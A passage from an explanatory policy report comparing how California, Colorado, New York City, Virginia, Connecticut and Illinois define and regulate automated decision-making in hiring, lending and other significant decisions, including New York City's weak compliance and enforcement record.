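Both states exclude ordinary tools, such as calculators and firewalls, from their definitions of ADMT, but California does so only if the tool does not replace human decision-making. Colorado's legislature removed that condition. As a result, the Colorado landlord whose "affordability calculator" rejects applicants can argue that the tool is exempt, but a California landlord covered by the CCPA can't.

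### Which decisions are "significant"

The 2024 draft defined a significant decision as one that "results in access to, or the provision or denial of" something on its list. It gave posting bail bonds as an example of criminal justice, and groceries, medicine, hygiene products and fuel as examples of essential goods. In the final version, as PYMNTS quotes it, the decision must result "in the provision or denial of" one of the five remaining subjects.

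The agency removed criminal justice, insurance, and essential goods and services from the definition of "significant decision", along with the words "access to". It gave the same reason for all four deletions, which was that covering fewer kinds of decision would make the rules easier for businesses to implement. That reason doesn't explain why an automated refusal of car insurance matters less than an automated refusal of an apartment. Under these rules, a pharmacy chain will have no obligations to a customer whom its software blocks for suspected fraud, even if the customer urgently needs medicine.

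Removing "access to" from the definition probably matters most for software that acts before anyone applies or after an application is approved. Software that hides an apartment listing from some visitors to a website arguably limits their access to housing, but nobody has applied and the company has denied nothing. The agency also stated that advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision. It is less clear whether the definition covers pricing. Software that approves a loan has provided a lending service, but software that only sets the interest rate after an employee has approved the loan may not have provided or denied anything.

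Several smaller edits narrowed the list further:

- A decision based solely on whether a home is vacant and the payment went through doesn't count.
- Software that assigns work counts only if the workers are employees.
- The examples of education and employment decisions are now complete lists, because the agency changed "includes" to "means".

The second of these matters to delivery drivers who work as contractors. Using an app to decide which driver gets the well-paid trips no longer counts as a "significant decision", although using software to set drivers' pay still can. Colorado's act probably leaves out contractors, but it includes insurance and government services, which California's rules do not. A company operating in both states can't assume that a decision covered in one is covered in the other.

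### Monitoring and training without a decision

Unlike the Colorado and Texas laws, the early California drafts also covered harms that involve no decision. The 2023 draft would have let people opt out of automated profiling at work, such as by keystroke loggers and attention monitors, and in public places, such as by license-plate readers. An employee could have objected to the monitoring before it affected a promotion. The agency was also considering whether to include profiling for behavioral advertising.

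The 2024 draft kept much of this under the name "extensive profiling" and added a rule on training. That rule covered companies that used personal information to train ADMT "capable of being used" for a significant decision, for identifying individuals or for generating a deepfake. Coverage depended on what the technology could do. A general-purpose model can do most of those things, so a developer that trained one on Californians' personal data might have owed them notice and a way to opt out, even if it never marketed the model for hiring or lending.

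The ADMT duties no longer include any of those triggers. A separate duty to assess privacy risks still covers some monitoring of workers and students, and some tracking of people in sensitive locations such as health-care facilities. It also covers training, but the agency added an intent standard and removed the language on deepfakes and generative models. As a result, a developer of a general-purpose model probably must do an assessment only if it intends to train for one of the listed uses.

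Even the broad version would not have addressed the hospital break-in, because it would have protected the people whose data went into a model, and the intruder's victims need not have been among them. It would also have required developers to pass on the limitations they had identified, which might have given a regulator some information about what a model could be used for. The final rules require a company to give its business customers only the facts they need for their own risk assessments, and only when it supplies ADMT for significant decisions.

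The risk assessments also became weaker. The 2024 draft prohibited a company from processing personal information if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The final version of that section, retitled "Goal of a Risk Assessment", states an aim instead. Companies will report to the agency how many assessments they did, but must hand over the assessments only when the agency or the attorney general asks for them.

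### How much the narrowing saved

The agency estimates that 5,233 firms, or 10 percent of the businesses subject to its regulations, will have to comply with the ADMT rules. It says the narrower definitions "significantly reduced" that number. According to Privacy World, the agency also projected that the May 2025 changes would cut businesses' ADMT costs by 83 percent compared with the earlier draft.

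The remaining cost of the automated-decision rules is about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 for each covered firm. The total cost of the whole package of regulations fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, but cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the lower total, so the drop is weak evidence about the cost of regulating automated decisions.

These numbers are rough because the agency based the 10 percent on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology, and because a business can change its own status by adding a qualified reviewer. If many do, fewer than 5,233 firms will be covered. The agency put a dollar value on the benefits of preventing cybercrime but not on the benefits of explaining or contesting an automated decision, so its estimates also leave out the loss to people who no longer have those rights.

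### A loan officer who may overrule the software

Suppose lenders in Sacramento and Denver use the same program, which recommends approving or denying each loan application. At both lenders, an employee reviews every recommendation and may overrule it. The program recommends denying one applicant, and the employee agrees.

If the Sacramento employee understands what the recommendation means, studies it together with the applicant's bank statements, and can approve the loan anyway, the program isn't ADMT. The regulations therefore don't give the applicant a right to learn that the lender used it. By contrast, according to the National Law Review, credit scoring can be covered when it affects lending decisions "without real human review".

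In Denver, the same facts raise a presumption of material influence under the Colorado attorney general's October draft. The lender can rebut it by showing that the employee's review was independent and substantial. California's regulations contain no such presumption. A careful review can therefore take both lenders outside the rules, but the Denver lender needs evidence of that review.

The results for the two lenders differ if the employee reads the file properly but gives the recommendation most of the weight. The Sacramento lender is still outside the rules, since the test doesn't depend on how much weight the recommendation gets. The Denver lender would have trouble showing that the program was "not a substantial factor", and would probably have to explain the denial.

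California is stricter than the Colorado draft in one respect, because its reviewer must know how to interpret the output. The Colorado draft requires knowledge of the subject but not of the tool. An experienced loan officer who reads every file closely, but doesn't know whether a score of 38 predicts default or ranks the applicant against others, could satisfy Colorado's draft and fail California's test.

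Now suppose each employee has to clear 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Employees still have formal authority to overrule them, but it's hard to analyze bank statements in two minutes. Both lenders would probably be covered. The Sacramento lender would then have to notify applicants before using the technology and offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Unlike the Denver lender, it would have to explain a denial only if the applicant asked. The agency deleted a notice of adverse decisions from its draft, reasoning that people would already have learned of their rights from the earlier notice.

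Many California borrowers would have no rights under these rules even when a lender makes its decision without human involvement. The CCPA exempts personal information that companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that covers most personal loans. The agency removed a cross-reference to such exemptions as unnecessary, but the exemptions still apply. The human-involvement test matters more for loans that the federal law doesn't cover, such as a loan to a self-employed plumber for a work van.

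### Token reviewers and old spreadsheets

Consumer advocates argued that companies would appoint reviewers to escape the rules. EPIC (2025) objected that people "tend to over-rely on automated systems", so a tool that only assists a decision can still control it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarizes comments without naming who sent them, reports the concern that even "glancing involvement" by a human would exempt a company, which could in effect certify itself as outside the law. Other commenters pointed to New York City's hiring law, which they said employers had already avoided in this way. One group asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough "resources" and "time" as well as authority.

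The agency refused to change the text. It said its test was a "clear performance-based standard" and that a business using ADMT can't certify itself out of coverage, because doing so would violate the CCPA. That reply is close to circular. A company that wrongly treats itself as exempt has broken the law, but the agency first has to find out, and such a company sends no notices that might prompt someone to complain.

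The agency gave a better answer about time, writing that analyzing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". If a court accepts that reading, a two-minute review of a complicated file isn't human involvement. But the sentence is in a reply to comments, not in the regulation. The agency could have removed the doubt by adding the few words the commenters suggested.

Neither answer addresses a careful reviewer who has already been influenced by a low score, as the Boulder recruiter may have been. Unlike one of Colorado's August standards, California's rules give no credit for a judgment recorded before the score appears.

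Business groups complained that the rules were still too broad. Some said the rules would apply to decades-old tools for hiring, inventory or employee bonuses. One commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems and had to drop the phrase "substantially replace". Others wanted reviewers to consider only "necessary" information, because a duty to review everything "relevant" might never end. One group asked for an exemption for the search terms that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates.

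The agency's replies are mostly persuasive. Inventory software makes no significant decision about a person, so it triggers no ADMT duties even if it runs without human involvement. The CCPA refers to automated decision-making technology without limiting it to "solely" automated decisions. A reviewer does not have to analyze "all" information. If a keyword search removes half of the applicants before anyone reads their résumés, it is hard to see why the technique's age should exempt it. The agency similarly said that AI agents that automate routine business tasks are covered if a business uses them to make a significant decision without human involvement.

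The commenters' point about small companies was stronger. A company with one manager may not be able to tell whether that manager understands a vendor's score well enough, and the agency declined to give further guidance.

### Employment law uses the broader word

Employers in California must also follow the Civil Rights Council's regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against discrimination at work. The council's regulations on automated systems took effect on October 1, 2025, and extend the act's protections to decisions made with those systems, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. They cover a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" one made by a human. The privacy agency had dropped the word "facilitate" from its own rules a few months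 earlier.

If a large California employer used the résumé ranker from Denver, the recruiter would open only the 140 highest-scoring applications out of 400. Nobody would analyze the other 260, so under the privacy rules the employer would have rejected those applicants without human involvement and should have notified them in advance. The privacy rules would probably not cover a recruiter's decision to reject one of the 140 after reading both the score and the résumé. The civil-rights rules would apply to all 400 decisions, because the scores at least facilitated each one.

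California's privacy rules give people information and choices whether or not anyone discriminated, while its civil-rights rules cover only unlawful discrimination. That includes disparate impact, so an older applicant could rely on the gap in selection rates without proving that the employer wanted younger staff.

The 2024 privacy draft would have excused an employer from offering an opt-out for a hiring tool only if it had evaluated the tool and adopted safeguards against discrimination. The final exception requires only that the tool work for the employer's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate, so an employer can claim it without having checked that the tool does so. Under California's civil-rights rules, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant when a court decides a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, which neither Colorado's 2026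 act nor the Texas act does.

The civil-rights rules don't require employers to tell applicants that they are using such a system. They help someone who already suspects discrimination, and a rejected applicant can sue. Under the privacy rules, applicants may learn about the system but have to rely on the agency or the attorney general to enforce their rights.

### Bills that would have covered more

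Legislators have tried to combine the broader role test with duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, the 2024 bill with the unusually long list of subjects, would have required developers and deployers to assess their tools for algorithmic discrimination. She narrowed it to employment late in the session, but it still did not get a final vote in the Senate.

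Her next bill, AB 1018, defined an automated decision system as one whose score, classification or recommendation a person uses "to assist or replace" human discretion. The Sacramento lender's program would have met that part of the definition no matter how carefully the employee reviewed its recommendations. The bill would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and given people a way to appeal. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September.

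Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, went further than either of the others. It applied only to work and used a similar definition, so it included tools that assist a manager. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about such tools and barred them from relying solely on one to discipline or fire somebody. Amendments removed a right to appeal, and the legislature passed the bill in September 2025.

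Newsom vetoed it the following month. He agreed that employers could misuse such systems but objected that the bill would impose notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools. He also wrote that the state should first see how well the privacy agency's new regulations worked. Those regulations leave out most tools that assist a manager, partly because of the narrowing that Newsom had welcomed in April. Their requirements for automated decisions would not take effect for more than a year.

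## New York City's hiring law: what happened when employers judged their own coverage

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, and university researchers and state auditors have examined the results. Nobody can yet measure how companies will respond to Colorado's or California's wording, because the main duties in both states start in January 2027. The New York City law deals only with hiring and promotion, but whether it covers a piece of software depends on the software's role in a decision, much as it does in some state bills.

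An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example in which a tool advances 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84, just above the four-fifths rule of thumb.

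The audit does not cover age, so the Denver résumé ranker could get excellent ratios despite the gap between older and younger applicants. The law also does not bar an employer with poor ratios from continuing to use its tool, though discrimination law still applies.

### How much the tool must contribute

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines the tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning or similar techniques, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The City Council left "substantially assist" undefined, so DCWP defined it in April 2023, after two earlier drafts and two public hearings. Under its rule, an employer meets the test only if it does one of three things:

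- It relies solely on the output.
- It gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

The "more than any other" test is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". Suppose two Manhattan banks license the same résumé-scoring tool. In choosing whom to interview, one weights the score at 40 percent and experience and education at 30 percent each. The other weights experience at 40 percent and the score and education at 30 percent each. Only the first bank needs an audit, although the second bank's applicants can also lose an interview because of the score. The first bank could escape the law by changing its weights, and no applicant would see the change. Texas's abandoned HB 1709 later used almost the same test.

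DCWP narrowed some parts of the law, but its final rules widened the definition of machine learning and related techniques. The computer must still choose at least some of the inputs and their weights. The law therefore would not cover a formula that a personnel department wrote itself, but Colorado's 2026 act can. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law covers screening at any stage, so an employer can't avoid an audit just because a person makes the final choice. But the law does not apply when software searches a résumé bank or picks people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

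### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students look for the required postings as a job seeker would. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and the employers from a pilot search. They removed companies far from New York and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' finds, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

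They found 18 bias audits (5 percent of the employers) and 13 notices (3 percent). The result is nearly the same for the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, which had posted 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The sample leans toward professional jobs, so the rate may differ for warehouses or restaurants. The pilot was a search for published audits, so including its employers probably raised the count. The figure for notices is less reliable than the one for audits. Employers may send notices by mail or email, and the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

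The study found no posted audit for 95 percent of these employers, but that does not establish that they broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody would find it, or have paid for one and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no posting and can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in violation.

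Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law did not require them to report or explain that judgment to anyone, and it gave job seekers no formal way to challenge it. California's human-involvement test also leaves the first judgment to the company.

Some employers seem to have been confused about which tools the law covers. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other factor. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) made the same mistake when it described the audit duty as applying to employers that "depend solely on AI" to screen applicants.

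### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged that enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors interviewed city officials, read the agency's procedures, placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and rechecked DCWP's work.

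DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. DCWP had mostly ignored its own enforcement workbook and the city's technology office, which could have advised it.

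All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison shows that DCWP missed problems even when employers had posted the evidence. It provides no information about employers that posted no audit, which were the much larger group in the Cornell study.

The complaint system also worked badly. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that three of the 12 test calls went to the right place and that there were two real complaints in two years. Timko and Schmidt give no total but describe the number of complaints as extremely low.

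DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and receives almost none will have little evidence about compliance either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints better and review bias audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them.

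### Why so few employers posted audits

Applicants more likely filed few complaints because they didn't know they had anything to complain about than because their calls were misrouted. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which they would most easily learn from the notice or the audit summary. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply to it posts neither. Misrouting alone can't explain the shortage, because if real callers had been misrouted as often as the test callers were, two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts.

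The narrow definition and the weak enforcement made each other worse, and the data can't separate their effects. DCWP's rule took effect on the day enforcement began, so there is no earlier period to compare. No one counted postings under a broader definition, which might have led to more audits or been ignored just as widely.

Low awareness of the law is also hard to rule out. The students began searching less than four months after enforcement started, when the market for auditors was new. The 23 employers that considered themselves exempt knew about the law by the time they replied, but some may have learned of it from the email. The count of 23 also combines employers that reported using no AI with employers that reported using it but giving its score too little weight for the law to apply.

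Some employers may have had nothing to post because the law led them to stop using automated hiring tools. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The tools no longer screened applicants for those jobs, though a human reviewer might have been more or less biased than the tools.

There is stronger evidence that some employers withheld unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditing firms had clients that paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post the results. One employer took its audit down before the students began searching,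 and an archived copy has ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not learn why the employer removed the audit, and it may have stopped using the tool.

Those clients' tools were in scope, so a narrow definition doesn't explain their behavior, but money might. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win far more in a discrimination suit. That risk has probably grown in New York. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer may be liable for an AI system's discriminatory impact unless it shows that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

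The study and the audit together show that employers could decide privately that the law did not apply to them, that applicants and researchers could not check those decisions, and that DCWP rarely tried to. They don't show how many of the 373 employers without a posted bias audit were breaking the law. DCWP could estimate that number by asking a random sample of those employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the output.

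Sources disagree about whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has the power to demand answers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the hiring law gives DCWP no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be partly right, because an agency can have general powers that a particular law doesn't mention. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

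### Proposals and changes since the audit

Wright and colleagues would base the law's scope on a system's purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight an employer claimed to give the result. Both Manhattan banks would then have the same duties, and an applicant who knew which product a bank used would know whether the law applied. BSA's similar idea for Colorado would have narrowed coverage, but the purpose of a product built to rank applicants is obvious.

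The proposal would make employers audit tools they barely use and remove an incentive to rely on them less. A city could instead keep the narrower test and make employers prove that they fall outside it, as Colorado's rebuttable presumption does for some decisions. Neither change would stop an employer from hiding a bad result. To address that, Wright and colleagues suggest a central public repository of audits and a minimum acceptable impact ratio. They also point out that employers have no safe harbor protecting them from liability based on what they disclose.

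*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, a later paper by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), draws on audits collected by their firm, Eticas.ai. It identifies problems with the reliability of the data, the groups included and the way auditors calculate bias. A company can therefore post an audit on time that tells applicants little about how fair its tool is.

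DCWP has changed since the period the Comptroller examined. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. More investigators would help DCWP find employers that have misjudged their own coverage, but the agency still could not require the second Manhattan bank to commission an audit.

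New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how automated employment decision tools affect hiring and work in city government. It keeps the 2021 definition of those tools but also covers "algorithmic tools", which the city defines separately, so the study may include software that the hiring law misses. The city can also ask its agencies how much weight they give a tool's score, which the Cornell students could not find out about private employers.

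## Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and Utah: the same terms with different limits

A New York City employer can avoid the city's audit requirement by giving a score slightly less weight. State legislators have set different limits, often using the same words. A single hiring case shows how much the definitions in Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and Utah differ.

Suppose a distribution company fills 60 supervisor jobs in a year, and 800 people each apply for one of them. Software trained on past hires ranks the applicants for each job by their résumés. A manager spends a few minutes on each of the five highest-ranked files and picks someone. In 54 of the 60 cases, the manager picks the applicant ranked first. The company hires 40 of the 400 men (10 percent) and 20 of the 400 women (5 percent), a difference nobody intended or checked for.

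### Virginia: "principal basis"

Virginia nearly became the second state with a broad law on AI in decisions about people. Its General Assembly passed House Bill 2094 in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it the next month. The enrolled text of the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) copied Colorado's 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word. It also imposed similar duties, including reasonable care, a risk-management program and impact assessments.

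Virginia's bill kept the term "substantial factor" but made the test much harder to meet. In Colorado, an output needed only to assist in a decision and be capable of altering it. In Virginia, it also had to be the decision's "principal basis". The bill defined that phrase, which ordinarily means the main reason, as using an output to make a decision without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A score could therefore outweigh everything else in the file and still not be the principal basis if a person had given it real thought.

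The "or" between those two phrases allows two readings. If a decision had to lack both human involvement and meaningful consideration, even a manager clicking "approve" on a list would have taken the software outside the law. If lacking either one was enough, a careless approval would not have exempted the employer's software. The second reading is better because meaningful consideration is a kind of human involvement, so mentioning it would add nothing under the first. The bill's instruction that courts read consumers' protections broadly also supports the second reading.

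The definitions were also circular. A high-risk system had to either make the decision autonomously or be a substantial factor in it. A substantial factor had to be the principal basis for the decision, and "principal basis" meant the use of an output from a high-risk system. The same circularity appears in a February 12 Senate committee draft, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), and nobody fixed it before the bill passed.

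Several other changes narrowed Virginia's bill further. A system was high-risk only if it was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as the developer's intention, so the bill might not have covered a tool built for another purpose, even when an employer used it to reject applicants. The bill also excluded 19 technologies, such as spreadsheets and databases, without Colorado's condition that a technology lost its exclusion once it contributed to a consequential decision.

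Virginia also borrowed more exceptions from the EU's AI Act than Colorado had. One exempted systems intended to perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. The European law withdraws that exception from any system that profiles people, which would include software that ranks applicants, but Virginia's bill had no such limit.

The distribution company could therefore have argued that its ranking only prepared the manager's assessment. It could also have argued that the manager considered the five files. The 54 matches would not disprove that, since the top-ranked applicant may often have been the best one. The company's position was weaker for the 500 applicants whose files nobody opened, because the ranking was the principal basis for rejecting them under either reading.

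Even those 500 might not have counted as consumers. Like Texas's HB 1709, the Virginia bill listed access to employment as a subject but excluded anyone acting in an "employment context" from its definition of a consumer. A court would probably have tried to give the reference to employment some effect. If it had, the company would have had to assess the risk of discrimination, and might have noticed that it was hiring women at half the rate of men.

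The rejected women would have learned very little. The bill required reasons for an unfavorable decision only if the decision relied on personal data the person had not provided directly. An employer that ranked applicants solely on the résumés they submitted would not have had to give reasons.

### The veto

Youngkin vetoed the bill without discussing any of these limits. In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), he wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He called the bill a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry and objected to its burden on small firms and startups without large legal departments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged him to veto it on similar grounds, singling out the liability and impact-assessment requirements.

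The complaint about small firms had some basis, because the bill had no exemption like Colorado's for companies with fewer than 50 employees. But the bill would have placed no hiring duties on a shop owner who read every application properly. The argument from existing law is only partly right, because discrimination law mostly applies after the harm has occurred.

The narrow definitions would have reduced the number of companies covered without much reducing the obligations of those that were, which would still have had to write the assessments and run the program. That may be why the narrowing did not win over the bill's opponents, although Youngkin's statement suggests he would have vetoed almost any general AI law.

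### Connecticut's three attempts

Connecticut eventually passed a law by cutting the duties and most of the subjects. Senator James Maroney, who led the multistate group of legislators, tried to pass Senate Bill 2 in 2024 and again in 2025. The employment provisions of Senate Bill 5, which became law in 2026, still use some of his terms.

| Version | How the output must contribute | Subjects | Main duties of the company using the system |
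|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 committee bill | "Controlling factor", not defined | Ten, including criminal justice and essential goods | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice |
| April 2024 | "Substantial factor": assists in the decision and can alter it | Nine | The same, plus reasons, correction and appeal |
| Passed by the Senate, May 2025 | The same | Six, without health care or insurance | Notice, reasons, correction, a limited appeal |
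| 2026 act | "Substantial factor": meaningfully alters the outcome | Employment | Notice |

The committee bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined the software's role narrowly but harm broadly. The distribution company could have argued that its manager controlled the decisions, because the manager had departed from the ranking six times. But if that argument failed, the hiring gap would have counted as discrimination as long as it was "unjustified", a broader term than the "unlawful" in Colorado's act.

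The same draft had a gap for general-purpose models. It defined algorithmic discrimination as coming only from an "automated decision tool", meaning a tool that a company had "specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified" for consequential decisions. If the manager had pasted the résumés into an ordinary chatbot and hired whoever it ranked first, the chatbot could have been a high-risk system, but the result would not have counted as algorithmic discrimination, so the duty of care would not have applied.

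A separate section would have required developers, beginning in 2026, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "any risk" arising from the development of their systems. That wording could have covered dangerous advice or help with a cyberattack, which a discrimination test leaves out. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), a summary of the April version, does not include this duty. Developers of general-purpose models would instead have had to make synthetic content detectable.

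The April version would clearly have covered the distribution company, because a ranking that the manager usually follows assists in the decision and can change it. The bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025).

In 2025 Maroney again started with a duty of reasonable care. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2025) made "high-risk" depend on what a system was intended to do, much as Virginia had. A Senate amendment dropped both the intent test and the duty of care. The legislature's Office of Legislative Research (OLR, 2025) lists the provisions on reasonable care, developers and deployers among those removed.

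The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept mostly a right to information. A woman rejected for a job would have learned the main reasons for the decision and how far the software's ranking had contributed. She could have appealed if the decision rested on incorrect personal data, such as a misread job history, but not if the software had read her résumé accurately and marked her down for a career break. The Senate passed this version on May 14, 2025, according to the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, but it never became law.

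### What the 2026 act covers

Governor Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). The final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), covers subjects from chatbots to teacher training, but its rules for companies' automated decisions apply only to employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto point out in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) that these rules require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination".

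The act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output that is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision. This combines the central terms of both Colorado acts, but the definition of "substantial factor" is new. The factor must be one that "meaningfully alters the outcome", so it is no longer enough that an output could have changed the decision.

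In the example, the ranking clearly altered the outcome for the 500 unopened files, because it kept the manager from seeing them. Influence is harder to prove for the 300 opened files. The manager's record of agreement is good evidence of it, but the company could answer that the manager would have chosen the same people anyway. Connecticut's statute has no counterpart to the presumption of influence in Colorado's draft rules.

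The company would probably notify all 800 applicants, because it must give notice before the decision, when nobody yet knows whose files the manager will open. The notice must describe the tool's purpose, the kinds and sources of personal data it uses, and how it assesses them. It must also give the tool's trade name, which New York City asks complainants to supply.

The act gives a rejected applicant no right to learn the reasons, correct her data or have a person review the result. The 2025 bill would have given her at least the first two rights.

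The list of employment decisions is fairly broad. It includes hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and the notice rules expressly protect applicants, which avoids the problem in the Virginia and Texas bills. But the act excludes decisions about scheduling and "productivity monitoring". If a warehouse fires someone because software gave her a low productivity score, it is unclear from the text whether the decision is covered as a dismissal or excluded as productivity monitoring.

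The notice rules also apply only to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the act defines "deploy" as "to put an automated employment-related decision technology into use". An employer that started using its software in September 2027 could argue that it never had to notify anyone, however long it kept the software. A court might treat each new round of hiring as a new use, which would fit the act's purpose better.

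A vendor must give employers the information they need for their notices only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product to influence employment decisions. As in Colorado, if an employer decided on its own to rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot's vendor would not have to provide that information. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. For violations through December 31, 2027, he may first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

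### Duties that began in October 2026

The part of the act that bears most directly on discrimination took effect on October 1, 2026, before the notice requirements. An employer facing a complaint under Connecticut's employment-discrimination law cannot use its reliance on such software as a defense. The state's human-rights commission or a court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and how the employer responded.

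If one of the rejected women complained today, the distribution company could not defend itself by blaming the ranking. That may change little, because blaming a machine was probably never a strong defense. The language on testing matters more because, like California's civil-rights rules, it gives employers a reason to test, although a company that finds a gap and ignores it creates evidence against itself. The distribution company has no tests to offer, and the applicant can point that out.

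As under Colorado's 2026 act, existing law still determines what counts as discrimination.

Other duties that began on October 1 do not depend on an automated decision about anyone:

- Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose the key terms, including any power to limit what the customer can use.
- Makers of publicly available image, audio or video generators with more than a million monthly users must, where reasonable, embed data showing that their system made or altered the content.
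- Employers that give notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must tell the state's labor department whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change, as Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* explains.

The layoff rule covers a case that every definition in SB 2 missed. If the distribution company replaced 200 clerks with AI agents, the software would be the reason for the layoffs, but the company might not have used it to decide who kept a job. Connecticut now requires the employer to disclose the connection but not to act on it. The act's protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers also started in October, and its rules for AI companions start on January 1, 2027.

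### Illinois: the effect is enough

Illinois put its rule into the state's Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, an employer commits a civil-rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected trait. The law has no high-risk category or list of consequential decisions. The ban applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment.

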